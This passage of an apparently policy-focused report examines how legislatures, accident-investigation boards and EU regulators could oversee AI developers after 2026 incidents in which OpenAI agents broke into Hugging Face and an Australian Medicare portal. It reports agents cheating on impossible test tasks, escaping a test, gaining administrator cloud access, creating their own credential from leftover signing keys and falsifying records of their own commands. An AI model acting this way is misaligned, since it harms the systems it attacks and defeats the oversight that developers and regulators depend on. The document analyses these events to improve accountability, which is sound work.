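Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the Democrats take over in January. His inquiry could well continue, because the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, Andy Kim, also wants tougher controls. CBS News reported in November that the incoming chair of the full Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing separate AI hearings and would be able to seek subpoenas for them.

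### Australia

Two Australian inquiries wanted to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that a Senate inquiry chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens sent written requests to Altman and Amodei. A separate committee of both houses of parliament held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology.

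Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling the Australians because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is far more than the number on the public list of victims.

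In the same report, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors, costing more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. No committee has the staff or computers to repeat that search, so Casar's demand for logs would be more useful if it specified which logs.

On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company waited at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. Its email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

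A parliament can press its own ministers to disclose what OpenAI told them, even if it cannot compel Altman to travel to a hearing. In this case, the correspondence between the ministers and OpenAI embarrassed both sides.

### New York City

The New York City Council questioned Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under oath on 5 October, five days after Hawley's hearing. Meta agreed to come, but the other three agreed only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). OpenAI had not answered questions in person at Hawley's hearing, for which the Senate subcommittee had relied on an invitation.

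Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sent nobody to that hearing despite a subpoena. The Council threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company agreed to testify on 16 October, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. Its representative spoke about the company's focus on safety. Devin Kim, a former employee, told the Council that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. Menin said the company's testimony was not credible. Kim's claim is one person's account, but it is specific enough for California's investigators to check in their inquiry into Grok's sexual images.

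The companies chose whom to send, though, which limited what the Council could learn. When Menin asked them to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe, OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, said she didn't know and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. Dwyer's answer was defensible as a standard, but it avoided the question. Amodei, by contrast, has publicly put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press.

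The Council was considering ten AI bills in October, including some on outside validation and on humans' ability to shut models down. The testimony may help the Council write these bills, but a city can do little about a model that a company trains in another state.

### Three inquiries into Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg testified voluntarily for about ten hours over two days in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica affair. People mostly remember Senator Orrin Hatch asking how Facebook made money if its users didn't pay, and Zuckerberg replying, "Senator, we run ads." Facebook's shares rose 4.5% on the first day of testimony.

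Zuckerberg promised dozens of times that his staff would follow up, and their written answers filled hundreds of pages. The staff disclosed that about 60 companies had kept access to data about users' friends for up to six months after Facebook cut off other apps. Few people were watching for the written answers, but they contained more new information about this access than the televised hearing did.

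Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a British House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. In November 2018 its chairman, Damian Collins, learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of a small American app company, Six4Three, was visiting London. Six4Three was suing Facebook in California and, through discovery, had obtained internal Facebook papers that a judge had ordered sealed. A parliamentary officer went to Kramer's hotel, and Kramer handed over the papers after officials warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned.

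The committee published about 250 pages of the papers that December. The papers showed that Facebook had given some companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, special access to data about users' friends, and that Zuckerberg had approved a plan to cut off Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, from Facebook's data on the day Vine launched. Facebook said that Six4Three had selected the papers to make it look bad. This was probably true, since Six4Three was a party to a lawsuit, but the emails were real.

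This success would be hard to repeat, because it depended on a witness who had the documents entering the committee's jurisdiction. The Commons' power is doubtful even over people in Britain, as it has not fined anyone since 1666. When Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to testify to the same inquiry, the House only admonished him.

Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, after The Wall Street Journal had begun publishing the documents she copied at Facebook. She had also given the documents, which ran to tens of thousands of pages, to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senators could therefore ask about the findings of the company's own research, and Facebook couldn't dismiss her claims as a disgruntled employee's speculation.

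### What followed, and what caused it

People can easily credit a hearing with later events it did not cause, so the table lists the main consequences they might attribute to each inquiry, along with other possible causes.

| Inquiry | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's testimony, April 2018 | FTC's $5 billion settlement, 2019 | The FTC had announced its investigation two weeks before he testified |
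| Commons inquiry, 2017–19 | UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Ministers had promised an online safety law before the committee got the papers |
| Haugen's testimony, October 2021 | States' investigation, November 2021, and eventually the Meta settlement | The press had already published key documents |
| Hawley's hearing, September 2026 | FTC demands, October 2026 | The FTC's inquiry was already under way |
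| Australian hearing, October 2026 | Government work on AI safety laws for 2027 | The break-in itself, and plans that predate the hearing |

The causal link is strongest in Haugen's case, though it depends more on her documents than on her Senate testimony. The documents gave the states specific claims to investigate, and her testimony alone would have given them far less to go on. The states would probably still have investigated if the newspaper had published the documents and the Senate had held no hearing.

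None of the three led Congress to pass the law its supporters wanted. Congress did not enact a general privacy law after 2018. After Haugen's testimony, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but did not become law.

### Are hearings theatre?

The charge is fair for much of what happens on camera. Members of Congress typically have five minutes each, enough for a memorable exchange but not for following up on an evasive answer. Zuckerberg's two days of testimony and Menin's demand for a single number are good examples.

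It is much weaker against an inquiry that gets documents first. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified-advertising site that people used for sex trafficking. Its chief executive refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and a judge enforced the subpoena in August 2016. The documents showed that Backpage had removed words suggesting that girls in some advertisements were underage, then published the advertisements. In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Rob Portman, the Republican who led the investigation, also sponsored the Senate bill, so the inquiry probably helped cause the law. However, enforcing the subpoena alone took almost a year.

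Congress can also learn a lot by questioning people separately. Two House committees privately interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December 2026 about how the company's advanced chips had reached China, and interviewed its general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang and had told them that a customer's executive asked Huang for a job, which Huang had not mentioned. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) gives only the lawmakers' account of these interviews, and Nvidia declined to comment. But the method would suit OpenAI well. A committee could ask Altman, the head of security and the engineers who saw the first alarms the same questions on different days.

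A Senate committee then questioned Huang in public for more than three hours. It also approved, with no audible dissent, a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Republicans still controlled the committee, so a party will sometimes scrutinize its own administration and the companies close to it.

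Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the nine closed AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023, which gave technology executives access to senators and left no comprehensive public record. They argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills. This is hard to show, since the children's safety bill also failed even though its hearings were very public. Their point about records is stronger, because nobody can fully check what executives promised senators in 2023. The Nvidia interviews were also closed, but they were transcribed, so a committee can publish what the witnesses said.

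### Staff who speak out

Haugen brought studies of what was happening to users, while the former AI employees who testified in 2026 offered a different kind of evidence. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. His experience makes him a credible witness to the companies' culture, but his prediction does not prove what either company did.

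Internal records would be stronger evidence, but staff have reason to be careful about handing them over. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when the Council asked about the firings, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the alleged sharing was the reason. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. In 2024 the company dropped exit agreements that threatened departing staff with losing their shares if they criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to both Hawley's subcommittee and the Council, had refused to sign one.

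Haugen could rely on securities law because she alleged that Facebook had misled investors. The law protects people who report such violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and entitles them to 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. Employees of listed companies are also protected if they report suspected shareholder fraud to a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company sold shares to the public in November. But these protections do not cover an employee who thinks a test is dangerous but has no reason to think anyone has lied to investors.

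A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover other employees, and it gives no clear protection to someone who goes to a newspaper, as Haugen did. A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect AI whistleblowers nationally, but it has not passed.

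Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin has invited current and former staff to come forward, confidentially if they prefer. One of the Council's proposals would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. That might persuade someone with evidence of an offence to speak up, but it would offer nothing to an employee who knows about a danger that no law yet forbids.

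## Independent accident investigation and incident reporting

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which pilots can use to report dangers even when no rule has been broken. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. AI has no comparable national system, and no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft crashes.

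### From crash to recommendation

In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the collision is a typical example of an independent accident investigation.

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and after certain serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, such as a failure of the flight controls. The airline doesn't decide whether the event warrants an inquiry, and it must preserve the wreckage, recorders and paperwork until investigators release them.

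The NTSB sends its own team and invites companies, unions and agencies with technical knowledge to join as "parties". The parties help collect facts, but they can't send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB writes the analysis itself. It can subpoena anyone who refuses to cooperate. Staff usually publish a preliminary factual report within about a month. In this case it came out in March 2025, when the NTSB also recommended urgent limits on a helicopter route near the airport.

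At the end of an investigation, the board's members vote in public on the "probable cause". In January 2026 they blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and for failing to review data and act on earlier recommendations (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). The probable cause therefore included decisions that officials had made long before the flight. Investigators taking this approach to an AI incident would ask who approved a test with weak isolation, as well as which agent got out first.

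The recommendations aren't binding. The transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, but can reject them. Six months after the board's findings, the House and Senate still hadn't agreed on a law. The Senate had unanimously passed a bill requiring more aircraft to carry equipment that broadcasts and receives positions, but it fell one vote short in the House. The House had passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators the Senate's bill would have prevented the collision. She also said Congress could order the organisations concerned to adopt the board's recommendations.

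### Why the NTSB leaves punishment to others

The NTSB can't fine anyone because Congress gave enforcement to the FAA. Pilots and engineers are more likely to speak openly to investigators who can't punish them. The separation also lets the NTSB criticise the regulator, as it did over the Washington collision. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 for this reason.

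Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under the NTSB's rules, the ban covers its conclusions about cause but not its investigators' factual reports. Investigators can testify about what they observed, but they can't give expert opinions. A bereaved family can therefore use the data from a flight recorder, but has to hire its own expert to explain why the plane crashed. Without this rule, companies would have more reason to dispute the wording of the NTSB's finding of probable cause, because a jury might well treat it as a verdict.

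This arrangement hurts victims because they lose the support of the most authoritative expert. The manufacturer can also join the investigation, while the families' lawyers can't. In a study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, RAND warned that parties who expect to be sued have a conflict of interest. The NTSB says it includes manufacturers because it often can't understand a new aircraft without their help, and investigators would need a developer's help at least as much to understand a frontier model.

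### The Cyber Safety Review Board

PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's order for a review body modelled on the NTSB. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were officials and private experts who kept their other jobs, and it had no subpoena power.

In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board published a report on how hackers linked to China had read American officials' email the year before. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had somehow obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code the company's systems use to confirm that a login is genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired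 it in 2021. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed it to open government ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs it had paid extra for.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Its repeated questions also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company had written that the key probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. Microsoft told the board in November that it had found no evidence for this, but it didn't correct its post until March 2024. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers got the key.

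The board obtained all of this without a subpoena because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft sells so much software to the government that it had good reason to, but a firm with less to lose could have refused. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's future, recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), but Congress never enacted the proposal.

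Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. Microsoft promised to carry out the 16 recommendations that applied to it and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, although the board had no power to order any of these steps.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. This halted the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so the new administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

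### What METR and Redwood saw

No public body was responsible for finding out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to review the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the review in detail.

Press accounts give different lengths for the review because they count different things:

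- The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
- OpenAI set the scope at 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July.
- Virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven of those days.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* both give the scope as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers mostly read material from those dates, but OpenAI formally allowed the wider range given in the full report.

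The review was originally planned to last two days. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. To check how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They succeeded with only three. OpenAI ran a larger check, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the reviewers back to read about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agent behind another six.

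The reviewers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified the record of some of their own commands, in at least 96 transcripts. The published review would have missed this if OpenAI had kept to two days of access. OpenAI deserves credit for the extension, which it was free to refuse.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It seems to have done so. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to hack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board.

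The agreement left out most of what the NTSB would include in a probable cause. The reviewers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, why OpenAI's safeguards failed or whether its planned fixes would work. They also did not examine the considerable damage to OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself a new administrator credential. OpenAI used outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, for the network side of its inquiry. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was still reviewing how it responds to incidents that arise in training.

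### What they could not establish

Flight recorders are useful partly because aircraft can't edit them, but agents had gained the ability to alter the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The reviewers thought tampering unlikely but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

They had no access to the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the inquiry couldn't put the same model in the same situation a hundred times and count how often it attacks. Aviation investigators never have that option, because they can't fly the crashed plane again.

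The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

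OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except the review's basic scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The reviewers state that the published version omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text says so. The public still learned more from the reviewers than from OpenAI. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its employees.

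Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their willingness to contradict OpenAI about the agents' motive makes that believable. But NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because they don't need an airline's invitation to investigate.

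### If the FTC asks the reviewers for their files

CBS News, citing Axios, reported in October that the FTC planned to subpoena third parties. The report does not name METR as one of them, although the agency was already expected to examine METR by then.

A demand to METR might produce less than expected. The reviewers worked on OpenAI's premises and apparently left the transcripts there, so the FTC would have to get those from OpenAI. OpenAI also has the drafts, because the reviewers submitted each version to it for comments and redactions. That leaves mainly the reviewers' private notes and their messages to one another. The best reason to ask METR anyway is to check OpenAI's honesty, since METR's copies would show whether OpenAI had left out any drafts.

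Such a demand would also make developers more wary of the next review, because their lawyers would have to assume that a regulator might read any frank first draft. Even the published version carries some risk, since Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology quotes it in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

In aviation, the NTSB studies an accident to learn from it, and the FAA can penalise the airline over the same accident but has to build its own case. A similar rule for AI would let the FTC demand transcripts, alarms and emails from the developer, while protecting a reviewer's drafts and opinions unless there were signs that the developer had hidden or destroyed something. METR and Redwood have no such protection today. Until Congress provides it, the FTC would do better to get all the evidence it can from OpenAI before seeking any from the outside reviewers OpenAI invited in.

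### Proposals for a public investigator

METR published its own proposals in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address it. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and wants a shorter inquiry first to give the public basic facts. METR's own review in August answered some of the questions about the safeguards and the agents' behaviour, but almost none about training or remedies.

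Incident investigations depend on companies keeping the right records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan recommend that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

Members of Congress have proposed several boards since the break-in. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill in July to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department, with members chosen by the commerce secretary and other officials. Two later bills propose boards that are more like the NTSB.

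Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent board that would publish its findings and recommendations. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses, much like NASA's. An employee worried about a dangerous test could use the system without having to show that anyone had broken the law.

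On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

| Body | Where it sits | Who chooses the members | Subpoena power |
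|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Independent | President, with Senate approval | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security | Officials | No |
| Markey's board | Independent | President, with Senate approval | Yes |
| ROOT CAUSE board | CISA, part of Homeland Security | Not stated by Infosecurity Magazine | None mentioned by Infosecurity Magazine |

A board inside CISA would have trouble investigating CISA, and the Department of Homeland Security could easily dismiss its members, as it did with the Cyber Safety Review Board. Establishing the board by statute would at least stop a president from abolishing it by memo. Requiring Senate confirmation of its members would also help, but it wouldn't fully protect them, since Trump removed the NTSB's Senate-confirmed vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

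Which incidents a board investigates matters as much as its powers. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes Markey's board as covering attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure. On that reading, Hugging Face might not qualify, because it is a private company that hosts AI models. ExecutiveGov describes the board's scope somewhat more broadly. It would make more sense to base the decision on what the agents did, such as escaping a test or altering their own logs, since the same agents could have attacked a hospital. The ROOT CAUSE Act would let its board choose by majority vote under published criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That is more flexible, but it also lets a divided board avoid an awkward case.

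Neither bill seems designed for suicides or delusions among chatbot users. An accident investigator could still usefully investigate a few of those deaths by reading the complete conversation alongside the company's tests of the same model. This would require the family's consent and strict rules on medical privacy.

Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. This is weaker than the NTSB's protection unless the bill also bars plaintiffs from using the reviews in court. Otherwise, a lawyer could quote a finding that OpenAI's isolation was poor and ask a jury to find the company liable.

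Money could also be a problem. The NTSB has about 400 staff and spends roughly $140 million a year. If an AI board carried out 20 reviews a year, each using as much computing as METR and Redwood did, the computing alone would cost

20 × $400,000 = $8 million.

That is affordable, but hiring people who can interpret the results would be harder because the developers pay them so well. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of new models.

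These bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The ROOT CAUSE Act already has a sponsor from each party, so a new version of one of the boards seems plausible.

### Reporting incidents at once

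In October 2026, the Trump administration told AI companies to report incidents immediately and notify those affected. Trump had just announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI matters with the federal government. Congress had not passed an AI law, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for ignoring the instruction.

Two bills would set deadlines for reporting incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to tell the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). Developers could file an initial report and add details later (Capitol Releases), which would address OpenAI's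 excuse that it wanted to understand the Medicare incident before telling Australia. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security.

Both deadlines are for reporting to the government, but the time developers took to tell victims gives a rough idea of which cases would have been reported late.

| Incident | Days from discovery to telling those affected | Within 7 days? | Within 15 days? |
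|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 1 at most | Yes | Yes |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 9 | No | Yes |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At least 29 | No | No |

The definition of an incident could matter more than the deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill as written probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it.

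A reporting rule can also be too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been examining tens of thousands of incidents, and an agency that received all of them would struggle to find the few that matter. The NTSB avoids this problem by listing the events that require immediate notification. A similar list for AI could include an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, using a password it wasn't given, or switching off its own monitoring.

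### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could avoid some of the problems METR and Redwood had. METR and Redwood spent part of August negotiating over datasets, and they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. An evaluator already working there might have seen the warning signs in June, when stopping the tests would have prevented the break-in.

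Private evaluation of AI companies may lack two safeguards that federal bank examination has. Bank examiners work for the government, so the bank can't dismiss them. Federal law also lets a bank show its lawyers' advice to an examiner without making it any less confidential. An AI company that shows such advice to a private evaluator may have to give it to anyone who later sues. Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the most revealing documents from the evaluator, even if the chief executive has promised to share them.

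Even government examiners can become too close to the firms they supervise. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs, then fired her in 2012 after she found that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But her secret recordings showed that some colleagues were strikingly deferential to the bank.

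An embedded evaluator shouldn't lead the inquiry after an accident, because they are a witness. They were in the building while the warnings accumulated, and either missed them or failed to get anyone to act.

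## European regulators and laws written for frontier AI

The European Union already requires developers to report incidents, while Congress is still debating whether to require this. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

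The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed that. Under *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must

- evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development;
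- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. The Hugging Face break-in did little known damage, so it might not qualify. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also published a reporting template, which states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal.

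### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can use four powers, which become progressively more intrusive:

1. **Requests for information.** The Commission can ask for a developer's safety documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires it to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
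2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, a law firm's copy of the text.
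4. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission has unusually broad power to evaluate models. It can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

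The Commission can use these powers without opening formal proceedings. It can also order urgent interim measures before opening them, such as keeping a model off the European market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely. The Commission imposes fines through formal proceedings, in which it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before deciding.

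The AI Office may not have enough people to use all this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people when enforcement began in August. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. It would still be far from able to search OpenAI's logs without the company's help.

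### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Each company notified the Commission within a week of learning about its incident. The Commission's later questions concern what the companies did before and after the break-ins.

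The AI Office found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the scientific panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) lists the requests' three subjects as external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

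Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in the same speech, Punto Informatico reports, so the Commission has reason to look beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. But the known requests about specific break-ins went to those two. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, a French technology site.

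On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So no formal proceedings had opened by that date, and headlines saying the EU is investigating the two companies refer to this earlier, informal stage. The Commission hasn't published the replies or accused either company of breaking the Act.

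### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies' best legal defence is that the Act does not apply to testing. Article 2(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing.

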